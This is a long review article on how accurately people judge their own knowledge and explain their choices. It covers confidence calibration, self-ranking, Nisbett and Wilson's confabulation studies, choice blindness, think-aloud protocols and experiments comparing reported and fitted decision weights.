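# How well people can judge the limits of their own knowledge: explanations, self-rankings and confidence ratings

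## Three ways of reporting on one's own knowledge

Metacognition means forming beliefs about one's own mental operations, such as whether an answer just given is right. Psychologists first studied it mainly in memory experiments, and later in perception and decision-making too. Errors in these beliefs have practical consequences. A student who overrates her knowledge stops revising too early, and a physician who does the same treats a patient who needed a specialist. Researchers now ask similar questions of language models, the programs behind chatbots, which can also state how sure they are of an answer and give reasons for it.

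A student taking a multiple-choice geography exam is asked for the capital of Australia and chooses Canberra. The teacher wants to know how likely each answer is to be correct, so the student writes 90% beside hers. On the last page she has to guess her rank in the class, and she writes "top quarter". Afterwards a friend asks why she chose Canberra, and she says she remembered a map in the textbook.

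Her 90% is a rating of decision confidence, or how likely she thinks one particular answer or decision is to be correct. "Top quarter" is a global self-assessment, an overall judgment of one's ability in a field. It is also a self-ranking because it compares her with other people. Her remark about the map is a self-explanation, a statement of why one made a choice or how one reached an answer. Fleming (2024), in *Metacognition and Confidence*, counts a wide range of such self-evaluations as metacognition, including a student's nervous comparison of her own chances with her friends'. Everyday language also blurs the differences between them. Fraundorf, Caddick and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, acknowledge the complaint that "self-assessment" is poorly defined in medical education, where it can refer to several related but distinct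 processes.

### The task and the monitoring of the task

Answering a question and judging the answer are different tasks. The standard way to separate them comes from *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990), which divides mental processes into an object-level that carries out the task and a meta-level that contains a model of the object-level. The object-level has no model of the meta-level. In monitoring, information flows from the object-level to the meta-level. In control, the meta-level starts, continues or stops processes at the object-level. Nelson and Narens compare monitoring to listening through a telephone handset and control to speaking into it.

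In the exam, retrieving the name "Canberra" belongs to the object-level. The student's judgment that she has retrieved the right city is monitoring, and her decision to mark B instead of searching her memory for longer is control. Nelson and Narens suppose that people give an answer once their confidence in it passes some threshold, and that the threshold can move. If further searching turns up nothing better, the student may lower the threshold and choose a city she rejected a minute earlier. Her confidence therefore affects her answer, whether or not that confidence is accurate.

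Monitoring can also happen well before the exam. A student who looks over a list of capitals and judges which will be hard to learn is making an ease-of-learning judgment. Once she has studied them, she can predict whether she will still recall a given capital next week (a judgment of learning), or whether she would recognise one she can't currently recall (a feeling of knowing). These are all predictions, whereas decision confidence is a person's rating of an answer they have already given.

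Around 1900, psychologists who relied on introspection assumed that it gave a true picture of the mind. Nelson and Narens drop that assumption and treat people as imperfect measuring devices of their own mental processes. They study self-reports the way a specialist in optics studies a telescope, to find out what it shows correctly and where it distorts. On this approach, the student's "90%" is a piece of data whose accuracy can be measured.

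The framework fits decision confidence most closely. To rank herself, the student also needs to know about her classmates, which she can't learn by monitoring her own memory. To explain why she chose B, she needs to know what produced the answer rather than how good it is.

### What each report has to match

*The neural basis of metacognitive ability* (Fleming and Dolan, 2012) points out that any measure of metacognitive accuracy needs an independent measure of how the person did on the task. For decision confidence, the teacher already has the answer key and can compare each of the forty ratings with the mark for that answer. The one complication is that the rating a student writes down may differ from the confidence she feels. Nelson and Narens describe a person who feels strongly about two plausible answers but is allowed to give only one. She may report low confidence because she knows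 the other answer could be correct.

Checking the student's self-ranking requires everybody's scores. If she had predicted a score, such as "32 out of 40", the answer key would have been enough. She may get her rank wrong because she misjudges her own score, or because she estimates it exactly but misjudges how the others did. The exam is also an imperfect measure of the ability she means to describe, since one paper samples only a small part of geography and a good student can have a bad morning. Some of the mismatch between claimed rank and exam rank therefore comes from noise in the exam.

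Her explanation is the hardest of the three to check, because the teacher has no record of what caused her choice. She may have remembered the map, as she said. Or she may have ruled out Sydney because someone once warned her about it, or leaned towards B because she had just marked A three times running, and thought of the map only afterwards. Her answer would look the same in each case. Researchers could test for causes by giving half of a large group a version of the exam that lists Canberra under D, then comparing how many students choose it in each half. A reliable difference would show that the letter affected some students' choices, but not whether it affected hers, because she saw only one version.

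People get even less correction in ordinary life. The student gets her marked paper back and may see a class list, but nobody marks the errors in her explanation. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) point out in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people rarely meet evidence against their beliefs about how their own minds work. An insomniac who blames stress, for example, can always find some stress to blame. Even laboratory tests are of limited help for some mental states, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) gives the example of pain. A brain scan can identify pain only because researchers have already matched scans to what people reported feeling, so the scan depends on the reports it is supposed to test.

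Which reports researchers can score affects every comparison between the three kinds. Researchers can score anyone's confidence on any test that has an answer key, but they can score explanations only where they have good evidence about the cause, often because they introduced it themselves. Causes that an experimenter can introduce without participants noticing may be the sort that people tend to overlook. An error rate for explanations from such experiments and an accuracy figure for confidence from a quiz therefore do not describe comparable samples of what people ordinarily report.

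### Sorting answers and matching the scale

Even decision confidence, the easiest report to check, can be accurate in two separate senses. Suppose the student rates twenty of her answers at 95% and the other twenty at 75%, and gets sixteen of the first group (80%) and eight of the second (40%) right. Her ratings are accurate in the sense that the answers she rated higher were right twice as often. But she is still overconfident, because both ratings are higher than the percentage she got right.

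Metacognitive sensitivity is how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct, so a well-calibrated person is right on 80% of the answers she rates at 80%. The student has good sensitivity but poor calibration. A classmate who writes 60% beside every answer and gets twenty-four of the forty right has perfect calibration but no sensitivity, because he rates his right and wrong answers the same.

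Sensitivity is also called "resolution" or "relative accuracy", and calibration is also called "absolute accuracy". Fleming uses "metacognitive bias" for a general tendency to report more or less confidence than one's performance warrants. Nelson and Narens note that confidence can be perfectly accurate in the relative sense but too high on the absolute scale, so two researchers may draw different conclusions from the same data if one reports only relative accuracy and the other only absolute accuracy.

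Sensitivity and calibration matter for different decisions. With ten minutes left in the exam, the student needs sensitivity to choose which answers to recheck. The night before, she needs calibration to decide whether she knows enough to stop studying. Fraundorf and colleagues make the same distinction for physicians. Calibration helps a doctor judge whether she knows enough to treat her patients, and sensitivity helps her judge which of them need further thought. They also warn that a researcher can compare a rating of "80%" with the share of correct answers, but "somewhat confident" doesn't correspond to any particular share. Ratings in words can still reveal sensitivity if the words have a clear order.

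### What it takes to beat chance

For decision confidence, "above chance" refers to sensitivity. Researchers can measure this by pairing each of the student's right answers with each of her wrong ones and setting aside pairs with equal ratings. If her ratings were unrelated to correctness, the right answer would have the higher rating in about half of the remaining pairs. In the example, it does in 192 of 224 pairs, or 86%. This is separate from beating chance on the exam itself, where blind guessing among four options would get about ten questions right. A student could score far higher than that and still have no idea which of her answers were right. Calibration has no comparable chance baseline, and researchers measure how far a person's confidence is from matching her accuracy perfectly.

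Each student gives only one self-ranking per exam, so a single accurate or inaccurate ranking is weak evidence of self-knowledge. Researchers therefore compare claimed and actual ranks across many students, where chance performance would be no correlation between the two. The size of the errors needs a separate baseline, because if everyone in a large class claimed the exact middle, the average error would be about 25 percentile points without any self-knowledge. Sorting and matching are also distinct here, since students can put themselves in roughly the right order while nearly all of them claim too high a place.

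Explanations have no natural chance level, because people usually explain themselves without a list of options, and several causes can act together. If the friend offered four possible reasons, exactly one of them true, a blind guess would be right a quarter of the time. But beating a blind guess would be weak evidence that the student looked into her own mind, because she could rely on common knowledge. Most people know that students pick the correct capital because they learned it somewhere, and such an explanation will often be right. A comparison with another person is more informative.

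### Privileged access and the observer test

Privileged access is information about oneself that an outside observer with the same external evidence does not have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides the traditional idea into the claim that self-knowledge is especially secure and the claim that people sometimes gain it by a method no one else can use. Winokur (2022), in *Self-Knowledge and Interpersonal Reasoning*, uses "privileged" only for the greater security and "peculiar" for the exclusive method. Few if any philosophers now think that people are infallible about all their mental states, and a minority deny that self-knowledge is special at all. In the 1940s, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle suggested that self-knowledge differs from knowledge of other people at most in degree, because we are always around to watch our own behaviour.

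Nisbett and Wilson proposed that a correct explanation counts as awareness only if it is more accurate than the explanations of observers who have a general description of the situation and the response. For the student's explanation, a suitable observer would be someone who reads question 12, learns that she chose B, and guesses why. The same test can be applied to her other reports. A teacher who knows how hard each question is can predict many of the student's right and wrong answers, since students tend to get easy questions right. The student's confidence shows privileged access only to the extent that it is more accurate than such predictions. For her rank, a suitable observer would be someone who has seen her earlier marks and those of the rest of the class.

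How much the observer should know is partly a matter of judgment. Someone who watched the student hesitate over question 12 has evidence that the teacher lacks, and the student has it too. If Ryle was right, a fair test has to give the observer this evidence, since otherwise the student may do better merely because she saw more of her own behavior.

The result can be hard to interpret either way. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objects that treating similarity between participants' and observers' reports as evidence against access confounds the test. The student may truly remember that the map settled the question, while her friend guesses "the map" because textbooks are full of maps. Their answers agree, although only the student had access. If she does better than her friend, the test can show that she has more information, but not how she got it. She knows what she was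 attending to and what she has studied, and Nisbett and Wilson accept that such private facts will sometimes make her the better judge. They regard this as access to the contents of her mind, but deny that it amounts to observing the process that produced her choice.

A common claim is that people's explanations and self-rankings are often wrong, while their confidence in single answers beats chance. There are exceptions to both parts, since people sometimes explain a choice correctly or rank themselves well, and confidence in a single answer sometimes misleads. The claim also applies two different standards. "Often wrong" counts errors, while "beats chance" compares reports with guessing, so the same reports can fit both descriptions. The student's confidence was too high at every level, but it was still generally higher when she was right. Self-rankings that are nearly all too high can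 likewise contain information about who is better than whom. To show that one kind of report is more trustworthy than another, researchers would have to hold them to the same standard, and for explanations that means first finding out what caused the choice.

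## Why people misreport the causes of their choices

The student who says that she chose Canberra because she remembered a map is claiming that the memory caused her answer. Nisbett and Wilson proposed the best-known account of where such claims come from. In their view, a person explaining a choice asks herself what would plausibly lead someone to choose that way and reports the most plausible cause she can think of, rather than looking back at the process that produced the choice. The student knows that people learn capitals from maps, so remembering a map seems a good reason for choosing Canberra, whether or not it affected her choice.

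Nisbett and Wilson give the example of a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. They suspect that he worked out why people in general enjoy parties, then quickly checked that his worst enemies weren't among the guests. Knowing who his enemies are gives him a small advantage over an outsider, but he hasn't observed the guests affecting his mood.

People's ideas about what causes what can come from explicit rules ("I stopped because the light was changing") or from assumptions their whole culture shares, such as that flowers please the person who gets them. They can also come from experience, as when a golfer notices that he is always grouchy after a bad round. If none of these helps, people look for a cause whose meaning resembles the effect. Nisbett and Wilson compare this to guessing that a stranger is a librarian because he fits the stereotype, without considering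 how few librarians there are.

Explanations that come from such theories can still be correct. If a stranger hits a man, the man will say he dislikes the stranger because of the blow, and he will be right. Nisbett and Wilson expect people to be accurate when the real cause comes readily to mind, seems plausible and there are few other plausible causes. They expect errors when the real cause is, for example, the order in which someone saw the options or something that failed to happen. Small causes of large effects are also easy to miss. In one of Nisbett's earlier studies, insomniacs blamed stress or chronic anxiety for their sleeplessness and overlooked overheated rooms and late-night smoking.

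*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris and colleagues, 2025) names the theory as one motivation for "nudges", which change the setting of a choice instead of helping people choose better.

### Word pairs, stockings and a novel

In most of their studies, Nisbett and Wilson changed one detail of a situation for some participants but not others, compared the responses, and then asked the participants about that detail.

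In one study, 81 psychology students memorised a list of word pairs, including eight that the experimenters had chosen to influence later answers. They expected, for example, that learning "ocean-moon" would make a student more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, these cues raised the share of students who gave the target word from 10% to 20%. When asked immediately afterwards why they had given each answer, the students almost never mentioned the word pairs, although nearly all of them could still recall nearly all of the pairs. Instead they said, for example, that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

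When the experimenters asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably had an effect. To see whether these students had really noticed an influence, Nisbett and Wilson compared the number who reported one with an estimate of the number who had been influenced. Suppose that 20 out of 100 students who learn the ocean pair say "Tide", compared with 10 out of 100 who don't learn it. The pair then accounts for about ten answers, and if five students report an influence, the ratio of reported to estimated influence is 50%. The actual ratios for the eight target words ranged from 0 to 244%. For some words nobody reported an influence, and for others far more students reported one than the pair had probably affected.

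Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study came out of an unsuccessful attempt to find out whether the smell of clothes affected shoppers. Posing as consumer researchers, they asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether it might have mattered, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer. Another 378 people, who judged four different nightgowns, also favoured the one on the right. Nisbett and Wilson don't know why, but they suggest that shoppers may have a habit of waiting to choose until they have seen everything.

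People also report influences that aren't there. In a third study, 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read the full extract, and others read versions that left out a description of the baby's messy crib, a description of the baby herself, or both. Neither passage detectably changed how moving the students found the extract, with average ratings differing by less than 0.1 on a seven-point scale. But 86% of those who had read the crib passage said it had increased the emotional impact, and two-thirds of those who had read the description of the baby thought it had made a difference, mostly by adding to the impact. These reports were no more accurate than the predictions of students who hadn't read the passages in context, who expected almost exactly the same pattern of effects.

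Nisbett and Wilson found a further example in an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung from the ceiling too far apart for anyone to hold both at once. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people got stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging as he walked past, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third said that this hint had helped them. Their answers are weak evidence that they could observe its effect, because people also credited a hint that was useless. Maier had given some people this useless hint before the real one, by twirling a weight on a cord, and all of them said it had helped and denied that the real hint had played any part. A twirling weight is a more plausible cause than a moving cord because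 it resembles the solution more closely.

### Comparing participants with observers

The most direct test of the theory was an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, which Nisbett and Wilson describe. Women read a long file on an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied whether the file said that she was attractive, had excellent academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk or had been in a serious car accident. They also varied whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each of the five factors had affected each rating. Other women, the observers, saw no file and answered general questions, such as how much they would like someone if they knew that she was attractive.

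If explanations come from shared theories, readers and observers should agree, and both should be accurate only where the shared theory is correct. Nisbett and Wilson expected the shared theory to be correct for intelligence, because everyone has a fair idea of what should count as a sign of it.

| Quality rated | Correlation of readers' reports with actual effects | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' predictions |
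|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

For intelligence, the observers' predictions correlated 0.98 with the actual effects, so they were as accurate as the readers. For the other qualities, neither group was very accurate, but the two groups still largely agreed with each other. This is hard to explain if the readers were observing their own reactions, because their reports should then have differed from common opinion wherever it was wrong.

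These correlations are imprecise, however, because each compares averages for only five details. By the standard formula, a correlation of 0.11 across five points is compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.86 and 0.90. The agreement between readers and observers has the same weakness, although it recurs for all four qualities.

### Limits of the 1977 studies

Nisbett and Wilson say they chose their situations largely because they expected people to be wrong about what influenced them. They add that this attempt to bias the results mostly failed, because many details they expected to matter had no effect, many they expected to be irrelevant did matter, and their own predictions were no more accurate than the participants' reports. This is some evidence that psychologists rely on the same faulty theories as everyone else. But the situations still weren't typical, because people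 choose stockings for their price or colour more often than they choose between identical pairs, and they may well know when price decided their choice.

The details that the experimenters varied were also rarely the whole cause. If a cue raises the frequency of "Tide" from 10% to 20%, half of the students who give that answer would have given it anyway. If two students both mention their mother's detergent, one may be right and the other wrong, and the experimenters can't tell which. Nisbett and Wilson accept that participants may often have been correct to say that something else mattered more. Nihm, in *Self-reports on mental processes*, objects to inferring that people don't understand the causes of their behaviour from their failure to name the one variable that an experimenter manipulated.

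People might also give a wrong answer for social reasons. The shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Students asked how a harrowing passage affected them may have guessed that the experimenter expected it to have some effect. Cues to what an experimenter expects are called demand characteristics, and *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* concludes that Nisbett and Wilson's data do not hold up when these cues are analyzed. Nisbett and Wilson concede that both kinds of pressure may have influenced the answers.

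Neither embarrassment nor a wish to please the experimenter explains all the results. Embarrassment could account for the shoppers' denials, but not for the Updike readers' belief in an effect that didn't exist. A wish to please would have led the shoppers to agree that position mattered. The students had no obvious reason to hide the influence of a word list. The plausibility theory explains both why people deny real influences and why they report ones that didn't exist, which counts in its favour, though a mixture of causes remains possible.

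### Choice blindness

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick to catch individual people giving false explanations, which comparisons between groups can't do. An experimenter held up two photographs of women's faces and asked the participant to point to the more attractive one. He then laid the photographs face down and slid the chosen one across the table, and the participant picked it up and explained the choice. On some trials, each photograph had a copy of the other face hidden behind it, and the experimenter slid the rejected face across instead.

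Each of the 120 participants saw 15 pairs, three of them with a swap. The researchers dropped two people because a clumsy performance had given the trick away, which left 354 swaps. Participants noticed only 46 of these (13%) at the time. Even those with unlimited time to look at two rather dissimilar faces noticed no more than 27%. Afterwards the researchers asked increasingly pointed questions, revealed the trick and asked anyone who now claimed to have noticed something to pick out the faces involved. They counted a swap as detected if the person picked the right photograph, even if they also picked some wrong ones. Even with these cases included, participants detected no more than 26% of the swaps.

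Many participants therefore explained a choice they hadn't made. Some mentioned features that only the substituted face had, for example by praising a woman's dark hair after choosing a blonde. This is confabulation, a sincere but false account of one's own reasons. Others described the face they had originally chosen. One participant, holding a photograph of a solemn woman, said he had picked her because she smiled. He apparently remembered his real reason but didn't notice that it no longer matched the picture. Many other comments could have applied to either face, so it is unclear which one they described.

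The researchers also asked independent raters, who didn't know which trials involved a swap, to compare explanations from swapped and ordinary trials. The raters found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty. Explanations after a swap weren't shorter, and participants were no more likely to be lost for words. Participants questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but in only 5% of those explanations. Johansson and colleagues mention a "radical reading" of the similarity, in which ordinary explanations are suspect too. The evidence doesn't require that conclusion, because true and invented explanations can be equally detailed and confident, but a listener can't rely on those qualities to tell them apart.

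How often people notice a swap depends on the task. In three smaller studies on a computer, the same researchers found detection rates of 19% for abstract patterns, 32% for women's faces and 37% for men's faces. Eye-tracking in the study of men's faces confirmed that participants had looked at the pictures before and after choosing. People also overestimate their ability to notice swaps. Of the participants in the card study who missed every swap, 84% said they would have noticed one.

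Vogel (2024), in *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection*, reports that researchers have replicated choice blindness extensively, including for political and moral opinions, and that people sometimes change their preferences to match a choice they never made. Fleming and Dolan mention a version with supermarket goods, and McLaughlin and Somerville (2013), in *Choice Blindness in Financial Decision Making*, extended the method to investments and pensions. Johansson and colleagues had been sure that most participants would spot the swaps immediately if they knew to look for them. Vogel tested this and found that people who knew to look still missed some swaps, so trust in the experimenter's honesty can't be the only reason people miss them.

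Choice blindness combines two separate failures. First, a participant doesn't notice that she is holding the photograph she didn't choose, which is a lapse of memory or attention. Then she gives a reason for having chosen it. This second step fits the plausibility theory well, because she can look at the face in her hand and ask what she would find attractive about it. Johansson and colleagues draw no conclusion about the mechanism from their experiment. Vogel later scanned people's brains while they gave reasons for choices they hadn't made, and found activity in a network that people also use to work out what others are thinking. Vogel takes this as support for the view that people interpret themselves much as they interpret others. The support is indirect because the same brain areas can take part in more than one kind of thinking.

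### Smith and Miller's objections

Choice blindness appeared nearly thirty years after Nisbett and Wilson's paper. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, complain that psychologists had constantly cited the paper without building an experimental programme on it. Smith and Miller (1978) had already criticised it in *Limits on perception of cognitive processes*. They argue that Nisbett and Wilson used inappropriate statistical tests, defined causality incorrectly, left other essential terms undefined and stated their thesis in a form that no evidence could refute. They also reanalysed the job-applicant experiment and found clear evidence that the readers had access to their own mental processes. They think psychologists should ask under what conditions people have such access, rather than whether they have it.

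The statistical objections matter most for the job-applicant experiment, which depends heavily on a few averages. They matter much less for choice blindness. If a participant chose a blonde but explains her choice by praising the dark hair of the woman she rejected, we don't need a statistical test to know that dark hair wasn't her reason.

The objection that the thesis can't be tested is harder to answer. Nisbett and Wilson count a wrong explanation as evidence that people lack access to their mental processes, but they can attribute a right one to a correct theory. Even if a person explains her choice better than any observer could, they can attribute this to her knowledge of private facts about the contents of her mind. They never define the "process" she supposedly can't observe, so they can classify almost anything she reports as content. They describe an acquaintance who said he knew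 exactly how he had recalled his mother's maiden name. He had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. Nisbett and Wilson reply that the uncle's surname was only an intermediate result, and that the man still hasn't explained how he retrieved it. But they could give the same reply about any step of thought that anyone reports.

Nisbett and Wilson's narrower claim, that people's explanations come from general theories about plausible causes, is easier to test. They suggest testing it on stockbrokers, who weigh many indicators when they judge a stock. Researchers could ask a broker which indicators the average broker relies on, or which ones she was taught to use, and compare those answers with her account of her own judgments. If all of them predicted her actual judgments equally well, her account would add nothing. If her account predicted them better, she would know something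 about herself that the general theory leaves out. Nisbett and Wilson could still call this knowledge of content, but it would show that asking her was worthwhile. They also predict that people will feel certain about conspicuous, plausible causes even when those causes had no influence, which could also prove false.

### The stocking case reconsidered

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article, questions whether the stocking study tested introspection. It argues that sceptics wrongly expect introspection to reveal the psychological causes of a decision process, when its proper target is the process itself. It also argues that they confuse introspection with reasoning about a decision or remembering it afterwards.

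The first point means that a shopper may have been fully aware of comparing the stockings, hesitating and settling on the fourth pair, even though she didn't mention its position. She may also have been right about the immediate cause. If seeing the fourth pair last made it feel softer, and she chose it because it felt softer, then "it felt softer" was a true answer that left out an earlier cause. The second point applies because the interviewer asked for her reasons only after she had announced her choice, so she had to rely on memory and inference.

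Nisbett and Wilson could accept much of this. They say that their studies don't prove that people could never be accurate, and that testing that claim properly might involve interrupting people in the middle of a decision or training them to attend to their thoughts. They conclude only that whatever access people have to their thought processes is not enough for accurate answers seconds or minutes later. That is the relevant claim for everyday explanations, since people usually ask what led to a choice after it has been made. A friend who heard that the right-hand pair felt softer would conclude that it was worth buying, although it was the same as the other three.

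Another objection comes from a commentator on Newell and Shanks's 2014 review, *Unconscious influences on decision making*, who describes the stocking study as a case of "degraded conditions" because the shoppers had no reason for their choice that introspection could detect. Someone with good access to her own mind might be expected to notice this and say that she couldn't tell the pairs apart. Still, failing to report that one has no reason is different from failing to report a reason one has. The objection applies less to choice blindness, because the faces did differ and the man who remembered a smile seems to have had a reason for his choice.

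The commentator admits that a fair test would be hard to design. The person would need to have a reason for her choice, and the experimenter would need to know what it is. It is much easier to set up a situation in which she is bound to be wrong about why she chose.

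## When people describe their own choices accurately

In their 1980 reply to Nisbett and Wilson, "Verbal reports as data", K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that the accuracy of a report depends on when people give it and what they are asked to report. If the student thinks aloud during the exam ("Sydney is bigger, but no, it's Canberra"), she only has to say what is already in her mind. If her friend asks for a reason afterwards, she has to remember those thoughts and then interpret them, and she can make a mistake at either step.

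Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, summarise Ericsson and Simon's two conditions for trusting what people say as they think aloud. The thoughts must be in short-term memory and already in words. Someone picturing a shape must first translate it into words, and someone acting out of habit may have no thoughts to report. Where both conditions hold, talking should at most slow people down, although it may also interfere with tasks that strain short-term memory. Ericsson and Simon distrust reports that people give afterwards and any instruction that invites people to explain themselves.

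### Testing whether thinking aloud is harmless

Russo and colleagues gave 24 students four tasks: solving anagrams, choosing the better of two gambles, completing visual patterns and adding three three-digit numbers in their heads. Each student did one task in silence, one while thinking aloud, and two while describing their thinking right after each problem. Under Ericsson and Simon's theory, thinking aloud should not interfere with the anagrams or gambles, but it might interfere with the patterns, which aren't in words, and the addition, which fills short-term memory.

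The theory was right about two of the four tasks. Thinking aloud lowered accuracy in addition by 14 percentage points and had no significant effect on anagrams. Contrary to the theory, it also had no significant effect on the patterns and raised accuracy on the gambles by 20 points. Russo and colleagues speculate that students took more care over the tedious multiplication in the gambles because someone would hear their mistakes. Each accuracy figure comes from only six students, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain. Still, thinking aloud may change how a person thinks, even if she describes her thoughts faithfully.

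Students who reported their thinking afterwards, and could see only their own answer, made 4.6 statements about each visual pattern, compared with 17.7 from students who thought aloud. They left out about 82% of the early steps but only 30% of the later ones, and the difference was similar for the gambles.

Students who saw the addition problem again made 13.3 statements about it, compared with 10.1 for thinking aloud. Russo and colleagues call this a decrease, but their figures show a rise. The students may have worked through the sum again and reported steps they hadn't taken the first time. They may also have mentioned real steps that students thinking aloud had left out, since there is no perfect record of what a person thought. Russo and colleagues still think no other method gives as much insight into people's thinking, but they want researchers to include a silent group for comparison.

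### Comparing reported weights with actual choices

A person can forget how she made each of a hundred choices between homes and still know that she kept choosing the bigger one. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, a 2025 paper by Adam Morris and colleagues, tests this general kind of knowledge. Its five studies had 1,144 participants, of whom 723 made choices and 421 were observers.

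In two of the studies, people made 100 choices, each between two homes to rent. A table listed nine attributes of each home, such as its size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. In another study, people chose between real films, and at the end they had to watch the trailer of one they had picked. The researchers told everyone to pay attention to how they were choosing, but didn't tell them they would have to describe it later. Afterwards, participants reported how much each attribute had mattered to them.

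To check these reports, Morris and colleagues fitted statistical models to the choices. In the fullest model, the value of a home is

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

where each x is the home's score on one attribute, from 0 to 1, and each w is the weight that the person gives it, from −1 to 1. The higher the value of one home compared with the other, the more likely she is to choose it.

Suppose someone choosing between homes puts a weight of 0.75 on size and 0.20 on the kitchen, and ignores everything else. A large home with a poor kitchen (0.9 for size and 0.1 for the kitchen) is worth 0.695 to her. A smaller one with an excellent kitchen (0.4 and 1.0) is worth 0.50, so she will usually take the large one. The researchers started with her 100 choices and looked for the weights that best explained them.

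Only 40% of these participants weighed attributes in this way, though researchers in the 1970s and 1980s had assumed that everyone does. The others used one or more shortcuts. Some based their choice on a single attribute, some gave equal weight to every attribute they cared about, and some considered which home was better on an attribute but not by how much. A shortcut can change the choice. In the example, someone who counted size and kitchen equally would prefer the smaller home, by 1.4 to 1.0. When Morris and colleagues tested their method on simulated choosers, it recovered the weights almost perfectly and identified the right shortcuts for more than 80% of the choosers.

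For each participant, they then calculated the correlation between the nine reported weights and the nine fitted ones. The correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two home studies and 0.57 for films.

People who used a single attribute raise these averages. Their fitted weights are one 1 and eight 0s, so they get a perfect correlation just by naming the right attribute, which most of them could do. These people made up around half of the participants in the home studies but only 15% in the film study. Others may also have scored well just by knowing which attributes they had ignored, so Morris and colleagues repeated the calculation with each person's three most important attributes.

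| Average correlation per person | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, different pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Three most important attributes only | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |

Most of the accuracy therefore remains, though the size of the drop depends on the measure. In the first home study, leaving out the single-attribute people reduces the relationship from 0.65 to 0.44 when weights are pooled across people.

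The reported weights also differed from the fitted ones by only 0.12 to 0.21 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1. A high correlation alone would not rule out general exaggeration, since someone who reported exactly double her real weights would still have a correlation of 1.

Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, had people make 14 choices, each among three homes, jobs, colleges or romantic partners. They tested whether people who reported putting more weight on an attribute than others reported also put more weight on it when choosing. The correlations averaged about 0.5 in all four areas. This isn't comparable with the 0.80 for homes, because a person can know that commuting time matters most to her without knowing whether it matters more to her than to other people. Fourteen choices also give only a rough estimate of someone's weights,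 so even simulated people who chose exactly according to their reported weights reached only 0.59 to 0.65.

In another of their studies, the weights people reported on one day predicted about 82% of their choices between homes the next day. Weights fitted to the first day's choices predicted about 84%, so asking people was almost as useful as analysing their choices. It is easy to do better than guessing among three homes, which would be right a third of the time, because most people prefer a short commute and a good school.

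People can also know how they choose without choosing well. Cash and Oppenheimer had people pick one of three songs from descriptions and then listen to all three. Only 40% of those with a clear favourite had picked that song.

### Reporting the shortcut

People were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. Morris and colleagues described each of the three shortcuts and asked participants whether they had used it. In the home studies, 35% and 36% of participants got all three right, as did 47% in the film study. A random guess among the six possible combinations would be right about 17% of the time.

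Participants who had used a particular shortcut were about twice as likely to report it as those who hadn't. Some of the apparent mistakes in these reports may come from the fitted models, which also misidentified the shortcuts of some simulated participants. Even so, many people could say which factors had mattered to them but not how they had combined them.

### What observers could work out

Each of the 421 observers saw all 100 choices of one participant and tried to report that person's weights and shortcuts. Unlike the original choosers, the observers earned a bonus for accuracy. This makes the test much stricter than the job-applicant experiment, where observers never saw the file. It is close to the test Nisbett and Wilson had proposed for stockbrokers.

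The observers did worse than the choosers. For homes, their average correlation was about 0.63, compared with 0.80 for the choosers. For films, it was about 0.32, compared with 0.57. Choosers were also 24% to 35% more likely than observers to report the right combination of shortcuts, although their advantage on one of the film measures could have been due to chance.

The observers' scores show that an outsider can learn a good deal from someone's choices, so part of the choosers' accuracy does not require introspection. The choosers' advantage over the observers also does not prove that they observed their own thinking. A person from Manhattan may report a low weight on size because she already knows that she cares less about space than most people do.

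Morris and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference, because observers who resembled their chooser in age, race and similar traits did no better, and choosers with more experience of renting homes or picking films were no more accurate. But two people of the same age and race can have very different tastes. The observers also always learned the choice after seven seconds, so they couldn't see how long the chooser had hesitated. The results are good evidence of privileged access but don't show where it comes from.

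Specialists had expected less self-knowledge. On average, 147 decision scientists predicted a correlation of 0.44 for the weights in the home studies, and senior faculty predicted 0.32. The highest prediction was 0.80, made by only three people. But the specialists' average prediction for the shortcuts, 36%, was almost exactly right.

### Confidence in an explanation

Individual accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, but Morris and colleagues don't directly test in their main analyses whether people can tell how good their own explanations are. Participants filled in questionnaires about introspection, including one on self-reflection and insight, but their scores didn't predict how accurately they described their choices. Morris and colleagues conclude that feeling insightful is separate from being accurate. However, a questionnaire about general self-understanding is more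 like a global self-assessment than like writing 90% beside a particular answer.

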